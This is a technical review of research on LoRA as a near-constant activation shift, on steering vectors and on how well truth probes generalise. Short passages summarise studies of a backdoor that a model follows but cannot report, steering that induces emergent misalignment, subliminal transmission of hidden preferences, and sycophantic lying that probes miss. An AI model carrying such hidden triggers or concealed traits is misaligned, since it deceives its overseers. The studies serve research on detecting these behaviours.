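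| Benchmarks | Shared part only | Shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| 2 maps | 74% | 26% |

On the tasks, the two figures add up to well over 100%, so neither part is essential. For example, if a correct answer needs a push of 2, and LoRA supplies 3 through the shared part and 2 through the varying part, either part is enough on its own. Two other ways of removing the shared part left even more of the improvement, 75% and 84%. So there is good evidence that a constant addition can produce most of the gain on the tasks, but much weaker evidence that LoRA depends on it. The dependence is clearer for the traits and maps.

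In about a third of the training runs on the tasks, LoRA raised accuracy by less than five percentage points, so the 85% comes mostly from tasks where LoRA helped more. The figure ranged from 66% on HellaSwag, where the model picks a likely continuation, to 99% on sorting encyclopedia articles by topic.

The results also depend heavily on which tokens are used to compute μ. When Gröger and colleagues averaged over all the prompt tokens instead of using only the last one, the shared part alone kept 70% of the gain on the tasks and LoRA without it kept 93%, the reverse of the order found with the last token. They conclude that the gain relies on what LoRA adds at the last token, where the model is about to answer. "The part shared by all inputs" is therefore less well defined than the formula suggests.

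LoRA's low rank doesn't create the constant part of the change, but training without that restriction seems to rely on it less. When Gröger and colleagues trained the same matrices without the low-rank restriction, the scores improved by about the same amount. The constant part alone kept 69% of the gain on the traits, compared with 87% for LoRA, and 74% of the gain on the transformations, compared with 91%. For full fine-tuning, they couldn't remove one part in the same way, so they measured only how similar the changes were across inputs (a cosine of 0.90).

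### Training only the constant part

If a constant is enough, one can skip the matrices and train it directly. Gröger and colleagues call their version a shift adapter. It is a trained vector at every layer ℓ, added at every token while all the original weights stay frozen:

h_ℓ becomes h_ℓ + b_ℓ

For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, that is 43,008 trained numbers, compared with 9.2 million for rank-8 LoRA.

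Averaged over the 17 tasks and 18 models, the shift adapter reached an accuracy of 0.746, LoRA 0.745 and the unmodified models 0.620. The shift adapter and LoRA differed by at most 0.012 on any single task. Full fine-tuning reached 0.718, but it ran for just 500 training steps and might have done better with more. The learning rate was chosen separately for each method, model and task. This tuning mattered more for the shift adapter than for LoRA, because the shift adapter's best rates varied by a factor of up to 1,000.

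The two methods also solved mostly the same questions. Of the questions that the original model got wrong and one method got right, the other method typically got 82% right too, while random overlap would give 51%. Two training runs of the same method agreed about as often. The researchers trained the vectors and LoRA independently, but the vectors had an average cosine of 0.64 with the shared part of LoRA's change, compared with 0.06 for a LoRA with random weights.

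A constant vector can do this even though different questions need different answers, because the frozen later layers are not linear and the same addition can affect inputs differently. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, x − 3), and two inputs give x = 1 and x = 2.5. The neuron outputs 0 for both. If we add 1 to each x, it outputs 0 for the first input and 0.5 for the second. A constant vector is still added to every input, whereas even a rank-1 LoRA can vary what it adds depending on the input. This limitation matters less if the model already distinguishes the inputs.

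*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) argues mathematically that, to a first approximation, a small change in weights is equivalent to a shift in activations. The approximation can break down when the changes are large. Training changes to each layer's output came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% of the parameters.

### What the original model has to know already

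The maps are the hardest case for a constant vector, because the model couldn't have learned an arbitrary table in pretraining. On the lookup table, the part of LoRA's change that was shared across inputs kept only 64% of the gain. A shift adapter trained directly on such a table could still learn up to about 200 entries, compared with 500 for LoRA.

Both methods memorised the letters they were trained on. After training on eight of the 26 letters, the shift adapter answered 28% of prompts that began with one of those letters and 0.1% of the others. LoRA answered 48% of the prompts with trained letters and none of the others. But on the traits and transformations, the shift adapter needed only 32 training examples to get most of its full gain on new instructions.

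A linear probe on the original model was a good predictor of when a constant vector would work. Gröger and colleagues made up six rules for classifying lists of invented words, such as by the first letter or by the remainder when the number of vowels is divided by three. Whenever a shift adapter learned a rule in one of four models, a probe could already predict the answer from that model's original activations. For the vowel rule, the probe and the shift adapter both stayed near the 33% expected from guessing. A rank-64 LoRA reached 55% in one model and 52% in another, so LoRA can add something that a constant vector can't, though its accuracy was still modest.

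The same contrast appeared between copies of OLMo-2-7B released from different points in its pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA could get the model to answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. Shift adapters worked for seven or eight, and the shared part of LoRA's change worked for none. After 105 billion tokens, the shared part alone worked for 37 to 40 scripts and shift adapters for 38 to 41. LoRA worked like a constant vector only once the model had learned enough for a constant vector to be sufficient.

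Image generators show a milder version of the same limit. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), fine-tuning taught a generator to draw six fictional people. Trained vectors recovered 68 to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more.

The training data in the study of language models also made a constant direction more likely. For the traits, each model learned from its own answers, written with an instruction such as to talk like a pirate. The model could already show the trait when instructed, so training only had to replace the instruction. Each adapter also learned only one task or behaviour. A single vector may not be enough for a model that has to learn many things at once.

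### Why a difference of means misses the vector

A constant vector can exist without being easy to find. Gröger and colleagues compared their trained vectors with three extracted ones: a difference of means, a principal component, and a vector taken from the effect of worked examples in the prompt. They tried each at the best single layer and at all layers, chose among five strengths using 200 instructions, and tested on 800 others.

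| Behaviour | Trained vectors | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Pirate | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Copying the input | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Returning the last word | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Cipher | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Lookup table | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| All nine behaviours | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The researchers picked the best of the six variants using the test results, which favoured the extracted vectors. But the scoring for French and the two personas favoured the trained vectors. It measured how many words an answer shared with the one the model writes when told to show the trait, so a good pirate answer in different words scored low. The trained vectors had learned from answers of that kind. The two methods tied on bullet points, the only trait scored by a simple rule. Scoring by shared words can't explain the results for copying or for the lookup table,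 where an answer was either right or wrong.

AxBench is a fairer test in this respect, because a language model judges whether the concept appears in the answer. On Gemma-2-2B, the shift adapter scored 0.87 out of 2, LoRA 0.91 and the difference of means 0.21. These answers were shorter than in the original benchmark, but the result agrees with Wu, Yu and colleagues' finding that a trained constant vector at a single layer does about as well as LoRA.

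The difference of means did poorly because of its direction, not because the strength was too low. At its best strength, it averaged 0.26 out of 2 for the presence of the concept, compared with 0.97 for the trained vectors. At twice that strength, the text became incoherent and the overall score dropped to 0.02.

The ranking reverses when the methods are used to detect concepts instead of to steer. When Gröger and colleagues used the trained vectors for detection, the AUROC was only 0.57, and LoRA's was 0.69. The difference of means had averaged 0.94 in the original benchmark. The setups differ, but the gap is so wide that the vectors that steer best here probably describe poorly how texts with the concept differ from texts without it.

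The difference of means describes finished texts, but not what makes a model write them. Copying is an extreme case, because the model has to start attending to its input in a certain way, yet the finished copies may have little in common with one another.

A different subtraction captures what fine-tuning changed, because it compares two models on the same texts:

effect of fine-tuning = average h_tuned(x) − average h_original(x)

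*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds this vector to the original model to reproduce emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. But finding the vector this way requires fine-tuning a model first, so the method can't replace fine-tuning.

### A steering vector that carries over

Most of these tests used new examples of the same kind as the training data. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied cases where fine-tuning affects answers to questions surprisingly unlike the training data. In one, they trained Gemma 3 12B on the distances between "City 12345" and other cities, then asked it for the city's real name and facts about it. In another, they trained the model to pick the risky option in made-up scenarios, then tested whether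 it would describe itself as risk-seeking.

Researchers trained rank-64 LoRAs on a single layer and compared the vectors these added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of vectors lay along the same line, so the LoRA had learned to add varying amounts of one direction. When the researchers extracted that direction and added it by itself, it matched LoRA at some early layers on the task of identifying a function from examples, but it was less reliable overall.

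Vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on these out-of-distribution tests, with one exception where both failed. For the cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the code name, so it was the same in every prompt but was not added at every token. They suggest that the model already has a general representation of a concept such as riskiness, and that LoRA and a trained vector both push towards it, which also affects the other circuits that use it.

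The choice of layers for LoRA mattered at least as much as using LoRA at all. When applied to all layers, it almost completely failed the tests on cities and functions, but it could pass when applied to one well-chosen layer, especially on functions. The researchers think that using a single layer probably helped by preventing overfitting.

The exception was a backdoor, in which the model should take risks only when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. The vector was always added at the last token, yet the model learned to follow the trigger almost perfectly on new prompts. The vector seems to work by changing what the last token attends to, so that the token receives information from the trigger only when the trigger is present. But neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor.

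For the cities, the obvious way to extract a vector is to subtract the average activation for "City 12345" from the average for "London". This vector also worked well at early layers. But for the functions where Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds, trained vectors barely resembled extracted ones. Vectors from different training runs also had low cosines with one another, so many different vectors can evidently produce the same behavior. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found something similar for mathematical reasoning. A vector trained at any one of many layers recovered a good part of the gain from full fine-tuning, but the effect of an early vector at a later layer was almost at right angles to the vector trained there.

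### Mathematical reasoning

LoRA still does slightly better on harder tasks. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes attempts that reach the right answer more likely. They used two sets of problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and also tested models on the set they weren't trained on. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models.

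| Trained on → tested on | Original | Vectors | Rank-4 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K → GSM8K | 24.3% | 77.8% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| MATH → MATH | 15.9% | 47.4% | 49.4% | 48.7% |
| GSM8K → MATH | 15.9% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| MATH → GSM8K | 24.3% | 68.8% | 73.0% | 72.1% |

The vectors recover most of the gain in every case. In Sinii and colleagues' results, LoRA more often narrows the remaining gap to full fine-tuning than closes it. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and tested it on new GSM8K problems, for example, the vectors were 6.1 points behind full fine-tuning and LoRA was 2.3 points behind. Sinii and colleagues still write that LoRA always closes the gap, and they attribute this to its finer control over what it adds.

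On unfamiliar problems, the constant vectors were not consistently better or worse than LoRA and full fine-tuning. When trained on school problems and tested on competition problems, the vectors tied with LoRA, and both beat full fine-tuning. In the other direction, the vectors did worse than both other methods. This is a mild shift, since both sets are mathematics problems with checkable answers. Part of the improvement probably came from learning the required answer format rather than from better reasoning. Two of the original models scored around 1% on GSM8K, and answers counted only if they were in that format.

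### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, unlike the cases so far, the training examples don't visibly show what the model learns. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it generate sequences of numbers. They filter out anything related to cats and fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then outputs "cat" more often than before fine-tuning.

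Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this mostly by a single vector. They computed two average differences on the same number prompts:

v_teacher = average h(with "You love cats") − average h(with a neutral instruction)

v_student = average h(student) − average h(original model)

During training, the student's change became closely aligned with v_teacher. Removing v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers left students with almost no preference for cats. Adding v_teacher in place of the instruction still passed the preference to the student. Undoing the student's change along its own vector, v_student, had a weaker result, removing more than half of the effect but not all of it.

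Here a difference of means does find a vector that works, probably because the prompts were identical except for the instruction, so the subtraction isolated the instruction's effect on the model. In AxBench, the difference of means compares different texts written by two different models. But for four of the 16 animals, adding v_teacher never changed the model's stated preference, and those preferences didn't pass to students either.

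Blank and colleagues also replaced the instruction with random vectors. Students still learned to imitate these vectors, though they had no recognisable meaning. It makes sense that LoRA recovers a constant vector when a constant vector produced the data. The experiment doesn't show that LoRA would do the same with data from other sources, such as answers written by people.

The student learned the preference when it was trained with LoRA and the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. It didn't learn the preference with plain gradient descent, even when it fitted the numbers about as well. Full fine-tuning also failed to transmit it.

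### When the constant part is the problem

The shared part may not be the part that generalises well. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking cakes. They averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations over the first few tokens of random web pages. Adding more of this vector made the models write about their training topic when asked for something else. For example, a model trained on the cake facts answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text resembling a baking manual.

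Minder and colleagues then replaced the component along this vector with its value in the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning texts got worse in all three models they tested, as expected if the vector encodes the topic, and predictions of unrelated text got better in two. They take this as a sign of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by always making words about cakes more likely.

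Mixing in unrelated text weakened the vector a lot, even at one unrelated example for every ten about the topic. In one model, though, the mixing also made the model learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no such trace. A large constant part may therefore be typical of narrow fine-tuning rather than fine-tuning in general, and Gröger and colleagues' adapters were all narrow.

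### Consequences for unfamiliar data

If LoRA mostly adds a vector, its failures on new data may come from which vector it finds and how that vector was fitted. A trained vector could then fail in the same ways, because both come from gradient descent on the same examples and can pick up the same shortcuts. A difference of means is calculated without gradient descent, so its errors differ. Averaging itself may also help. When Gröger and colleagues trained three shift adapters on separate sets of eight examples, the average of the three kept 59% of the full gain on the traits, compared with 47% for a single adapter.

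However, LoRA and a constant vector can agree on familiar data and still come apart elsewhere. In the example at the start of this section, LoRA adds (4, 0) on average. Suppose the average input in the target data is (10, 6) instead of (10, 0). LoRA now adds

ΔW(10, 6) = (4, 3)

on average, while a vector fitted to the source data still adds (4, 0). What used to cancel out across inputs has become a constant push in a new direction. It could help or do damage, and no test on source data would reveal which.

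The main results of Gröger and colleagues can't settle this, because they tested on held-out questions from the same tasks. They also tested each shift adapter on the 16 tasks it wasn't trained for, where accuracy changed by an average of −0.004, the same as with a random vector. They didn't run this test with LoRA. Their AxBench results and the comparison on nine behaviours were also in-distribution. Wang and colleagues' tests were clearly out-of-distribution, and there trained vectors performed about as well as LoRA. But extracting the vector they tried for the cities requires already knowing that City 12345 is London, which the model had to work out. None of these studies fits a difference of means, a trained vector and LoRA to the same source examples and compares all three on different data.

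The results also don't transfer directly to graders like those in GENIES. Suppose a grader scores two responses as w·h₁ and w·h₂ and prefers the higher. Adding a constant b just before the scoring layer changes nothing:

w·(h₁ + b) − w·(h₂ + b) = w·h₁ − w·h₂

A constant can improve such a grader only if it is added at an earlier layer, where it changes how the remaining layers process each response. Fine-tuning also trains the scoring layer, which computes a score from the activations without adding anything to them.

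Splitting a LoRA grader's correction into constant and varying parts would be a direct way to investigate its failures. One could train the grader on pairs where the better answer is always shorter, keep only ΔWμ, with μ computed from those pairs, and test it on pairs where the better answer is longer. If the grader still picked the shorter answer every time, the shortcut would lie in the constant part or in the scoring layer. If it stopped, the varying part would be responsible, and replacing LoRA with a trained vector might help.

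## When does a direction keep working on new data, and when does it fail?

A direction is more likely to keep working when the individual source examples give similar directions for the concept and the new task is similar to the old one. It often fails when something other than the concept, such as the letter or label of an answer, also separates the source examples. Even a direction that works on average can have the opposite of the intended effect on many individual inputs.

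### Some behaviours steer better than others

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, computed differences of means for 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's attitudes or persona. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat and measured, for each question,

m = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

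The scores are logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Tan and colleagues repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the line's slope steerability. If m is −1 without steering and 0.5 at strength 1, the slope is about 1.5. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

The average effect of steering can be positive even when many questions have negative slopes. For example, if steering raises m by 3 for half the questions and lowers it by 1 for the other half, the average effect is +1. In several of the datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes, even though the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions.

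Steering works better on some questions than on others, partly because of which letter labels the intended answer. That answer was A as often as B in the source data, but the models were still easier to steer towards it with one letter than with the other, and the easier letter differed between datasets. Balancing the examples can't remove this bias, because it lies in how the model responds to the steering vector. In many datasets, most of the variation between questions had some other, unknown cause.

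Tan and colleagues tested the vectors on new data by adding instructions to the prompts. For example, they took a vector from plain prompts and applied it when the user's message told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. Behaviours that steered well on plain prompts mostly steered well on the changed ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. These correlations show only that the order of the behaviours stayed similar, and would be 1 even if steering lost half its strength for every behaviour. Steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen. The change to the prompts was also mild, since the type of question stayed the same.

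The same behaviours tended to be steerable in both models, with a correlation of 0.77, so success seems to depend more on the behaviour and the examples than on the model. The vectors also carried over slightly better between prompts that led the unsteered model to behave similarly. This is inconvenient, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

### Warning signs in the source examples

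Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to tell, before any steering, that a vector will be unreliable. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of these question datasets, computing each vector from 250 pairs. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two properties of the activations used to compute the vectors predicted how well steering would work on a dataset.

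One sign of whether a direction will work on new data is how closely the differences from individual pairs agree with their average. In the example with four activations, matching the statements by city gave the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), with an average of (3, 0). Each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with that average. If the differences were (3, 9) and (3, −9), the average would be the same, but the cosines would be only 0.32, so we would steer with a vector that resembles neither difference.

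This measure requires well-matched pairs. Pairing the same four activations the other way gives differences of (5, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is the same vector as before, but their cosines with it are 0.86 and 0.32.

The other property is how well the two groups separate along the line through their averages:

d′ = distance between the averages / standard deviation within the groups

Separation (d′) doesn't depend on the pairing. In our example, the averages are 3 apart and the standard deviation along the line is 1, so d′ is 3. Datasets with high agreement or high separation had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering moved the answer the wrong way.

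*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for agreement. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds a test with artificial data, where the true feature vector is known. In that test, measures of this kind closely tracked how well the recovered direction aligned with the true one.

These measures need only the source activations. However, Braun and colleagues tested them on new questions from the same datasets, in one old model, so the measures may not predict success on a different task. They also can't show whether the direction represents the intended concept. If every pair differs by the same irrelevant word, agreement will be high even though the direction is wrong.

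Collecting more examples can make a vector stable, but a stable vector is not necessarily the only direction for a behaviour, or the best one. With 200 to 500 examples, Braun and colleagues got almost the same vector each time they drew a new sample, with cosines above 0.99. But when they changed the type of prompt used to extract the vector, the cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. These vectors steered about equally well on average.

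### Is there one direction for truth?

Two studies, which differed in several ways, reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether a truth direction carries over between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common and usually transferred badly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang et al., 2025) found that probes trained on simple statements carried over to many other settings, at least in more capable models.

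| | Azizian and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe judges | The model's own answers | Mostly statements and answers supplied to the model |
| Source data | One of seven question-answering and maths datasets | Simple true and false statements on six topics |
| Target data | The other datasets | Negated and combined statements, exam and trivia questions, questions about a text, summaries |
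| Main models | Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with 7 to 70 billion weights |
| Layer | The last, or three quarters of the way through | About 40% of the way through |
| Standard of comparison | A probe trained on the target task | Chance |

Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. The standard for success explains some of it. Bao and colleagues count a transfer as successful if the AUROC is above 0.5, so the probe only has to beat guessing. By that standard, probes trained on plain statements transferred to negated ones for none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B.

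"Orthogonal" is also a strong word for what Azizian and colleagues found. Most of the cosines between their probes were below 0.5, but a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees rather than 90. Two random vectors of 3,584 numbers, the size used in their main model, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Their probes for two general-knowledge datasets had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well to each other, while the probes for biology and mathematics were isolated.

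The two kinds of probe may also detect different things. A probe that judges a model's own answers could succeed by detecting how hard the question was, because models make more mistakes on hard questions. Signs of difficulty in arithmetic may be mostly unrelated to those in biology. A probe trained on balanced statements about cities can't rely on difficulty as easily.

### How the layer, the task and the prompt matter

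Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, varied these conditions one at a time, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe in every layer on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, which means they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

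In-distribution accuracy therefore couldn't show which layer to use. At layer 12, which is in the transition, a direction that reverses under negation still explains about as much of the variation as a general truth direction. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, so some of the model's failures on negation may come from the choice of layer rather than from limited ability.

Task difficulty mattered even in later layers. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the model's activations contained a usable direction. Training on two-city lists didn't find it, perhaps because the model can solve the shorter task by checking two facts without counting. This is worrying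 for easy-to-hard generalisation, where people can label only the easy version. The statements with more cities were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the direction for simple facts, making it almost orthogonal to the one found without the question. The question improved some transfers too. Without it, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts, but with it they had an average AUROC of 0.96. So it probably helps to use the same explicit question in the source and target data.

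### General and specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models have both general truth directions and ones that work only for a particular kind of truth. Ying and colleagues trained separate probes in Llama-3.3-70B on definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and each probe transferred well to the other four categories. But none could reliably detect sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55). One probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them.

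That last result is weaker evidence for a general direction than it might seem. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0) in one task and along (0, 1) in another. A probe along (1, 1) can detect truth in both tasks, even though the two directions are orthogonal, and it may be useless for a third task. Azizian and colleagues found something similar. Adding up the probes for their seven tasks worked about as well as training one probe on all seven, but training on six tasks and testing on the seventh worked much worse. Ying and colleagues' transfers between five kinds of truth are better evidence, because they tested each probe on kinds it hadn't been trained on.

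They also looked for a better way to compare two probes a and b than the ordinary cosine. Their version weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the first entry of an activation has a variance of 100 and the second has a variance of 1, with no correlation between them. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their weighted cosine is

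(100 − 9) / (100 + 9) ≈ 0.83

because the first entry largely determines both scores. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine 56%.

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the 98% less surprising. If the target's own probe is nearly perfect, any probe that agrees with it must also be nearly right. The weighted cosine also requires a probe trained on target labels, so it can't predict transfer to data that nobody can label. The result still shows that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence that two probes measure different things. This weakens Azizian and colleagues' geometric argument, but not their finding that the probes transferred badly.

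The specific directions worked better for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are tiny, since a rise of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the right answer by only about 1.05, and they appeared mostly on questions where the right answer was already more probable. A direction that detects truth across many subjects may still work poorly for steering a model towards true answers.

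Steering can also fail when the model changes, even if probing still works. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, a probe direction steered Llama but gave no comparable control over a version trained to reason step by step, although a linear probe could still detect the same distinction there. The experiment used only a fixed vector of length one, so a larger vector or steering in several layers might have worked.

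### From text to pictures

Gan and colleagues had more encouraging results when they used their text-derived directions for counting and spatial relations in models that take images. They chose the layer and strength on the visual benchmark CV-Bench, then kept those settings for five other datasets. The table gives the average change in accuracy over three models, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Mean shift | Sparse autoencoder | Probe | Prompting |
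|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A (spatial relations) | 6.3 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| What'sUp-B (spatial relations) | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| BLINK (locating objects) | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| CLEVR (counting) | 19.6 | 16.9 | 9.9 | 2.7 |
| Super-CLEVR (counting) | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| All five | 7.6 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

Mean shift, a version of the difference of means, lowered accuracy in only two of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.3 points each. This is good evidence that a direction and its settings can carry over together from text to images and from one visual dataset to another.

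Idefics3's results on CLEVR have a large effect on the averages, though. Mean shift raised the accuracy of this Llama-based model from 59.8% to 94.0%, and all three kinds of vector raised it by at least 24 points. Without these results, the four averages would be about 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the order of the methods would stay the same. Without steering, Idefics3 did better on Super-CLEVR, which is meant to be harder, than on CLEVR, so something other than poor counting, such as the form of its answers, may have lowered its accuracy on CLEVR.

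Some of the other gains are only a few extra correct answers: three, six and two for the gains of 3.1, 6.2 and 2.1 points on BLINK, where about 97 questions were left for the test. Gan and colleagues also used a few labelled target examples to choose which tokens to steer, and they didn't fine-tune a model for comparison. The study therefore shows that the directions carried over, but not that they carried over better than LoRA would have.

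It's also unclear how specific the directions were. In one of the models, a vector for attributes such as colour improved accuracy on the spatial questions in CV-Bench. That might be because recognising attributes helps a model find the right objects, as Gan and colleagues suggest, or because many different vectors would improve accuracy on these questions.

### When steering only changes the label

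Steering can also appear to teach a model a skill when it has only made one answer more likely. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, that had to label a conclusion as "entailment" if it followed from a premise and "contradiction" if it conflicted with the premise. The model almost always chose "entailment", even when the premise was that Alice is married to Bob and the conclusion was that Alice is married to Alice. It missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test.

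Yuan and Vlachos computed the difference between a model's mean activation on contradictions it had labelled correctly with the help of worked examples and its mean activation on contradictions it had labelled wrongly. They added this vector only to problems whose right answer was "contradiction". Accuracy on those problems rose from 0% to 100%, and no other answers changed because the other problems weren't steered.

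Yuan and Vlachos then applied the same vector to 500 problems of types the model could already solve, a test they call Cross-Rule Transfer. The right answer was always "entailment", but with the vector the model labeled 298 of the problems contradictions, and accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. If the vector had improved the model's reasoning, these answers should have stayed correct.

The source data explain what went wrong. Every success ended with the word "contradiction" and every failure with "entailment", so the label was a perfectly confounded feature. The resulting vector acts roughly like a constant c subtracted from the model's preference for "entailment":

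g′ = g − c, where g = score of "entailment" − score of "contradiction"

If c is 3, a problem with g = 2 switches to "contradiction" and a problem with g = 5 doesn't, regardless of the problem's logic.

Other experiments support this explanation. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a constant to the score of one label gave the same accuracy as steering. Steering had its full effect when applied only at the final label, and no effect when applied only during the written reasoning before it. Random vectors of the same length didn't change the answers, so the effect was specific to this direction, but the direction represented a word rather than a concept.

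The main result comes from one very small model, although vectors from more natural sentences did similar damage. Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength fixed the contradictions without harming other answers, but their table shows perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1. The vector clearly failed at the strength they chose, 1.5, but it may not have failed at every weaker setting.

### Writing preferences

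Most chatbot users want something less clear-cut than a choice between two labels. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 vectors for writing preferences, such as a formal tone or the use of emojis, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each vector was the difference between the mean activations for responses that followed the preference and those that didn't. They tuned each vector's layer and strength on short questions like the ones used to extract it.

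Even on those questions, results varied widely. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal or informal tone were among the most effective in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the least effective. Subbiah and colleagues note that the successful preferences affect the whole response and are close to how these models already write. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but steering adds the same vector at every token.

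Many vectors had different effects when the task changed from short answers to summaries or emails. Preferences for headings and for addressing the reader as "you" transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. More preferences weakened in summaries than in emails, perhaps because summaries are usually impersonal. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because the short answers were judged by a different language model, on a different scale, from the summaries and emails.

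Combining vectors weakened their effects further. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two at once to the short questions, the average score for the preferences fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining them. With four vectors, most methods produced little or no sign of the preferences in the summaries and emails.

The combination formulas account for some of this. One method scales each of n vectors to length one and adds

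α × (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n

With α fixed, each of four vectors gets a quarter of the strength it would have alone. The text stayed coherent but expressed the preferences less strongly. Methods that kept each vector at full strength often made the text incoherent. Retuning α for every combination might help, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of preferences. The study didn't include a fine-tuned model, so we don't know whether LoRA would have handled four preferences better.

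### Checks before trusting a direction

These failures suggest five checks for anyone who wants to use a direction on new data.

1. Add source examples in which a suspected confounded feature points the other way. In the label experiment, these would be problems where "entailment" is right and the model wrongly chose "contradiction". With equal numbers of both kinds, most of the label's effect should cancel out of the average. This works only for features that someone has thought of.

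2. Hold out a whole kind of data, not just some of the examples. Choose the layer, token and strength without using it, then report the share of individual inputs that move the wrong way as well as the average. For a truth probe, the held-out data could be negated statements or a harder version of the task. Passing one such test doesn't guarantee success on another, but failing it is informative.

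3. Compare the direction with random ones. They should have the same length, or better still the same effect on neutral text, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. If the real direction has no special effect, the chance that it beats all of 19 random directions is 1 in 20. This check can rule out the possibility that any disturbance would do, but the label direction would have passed it.

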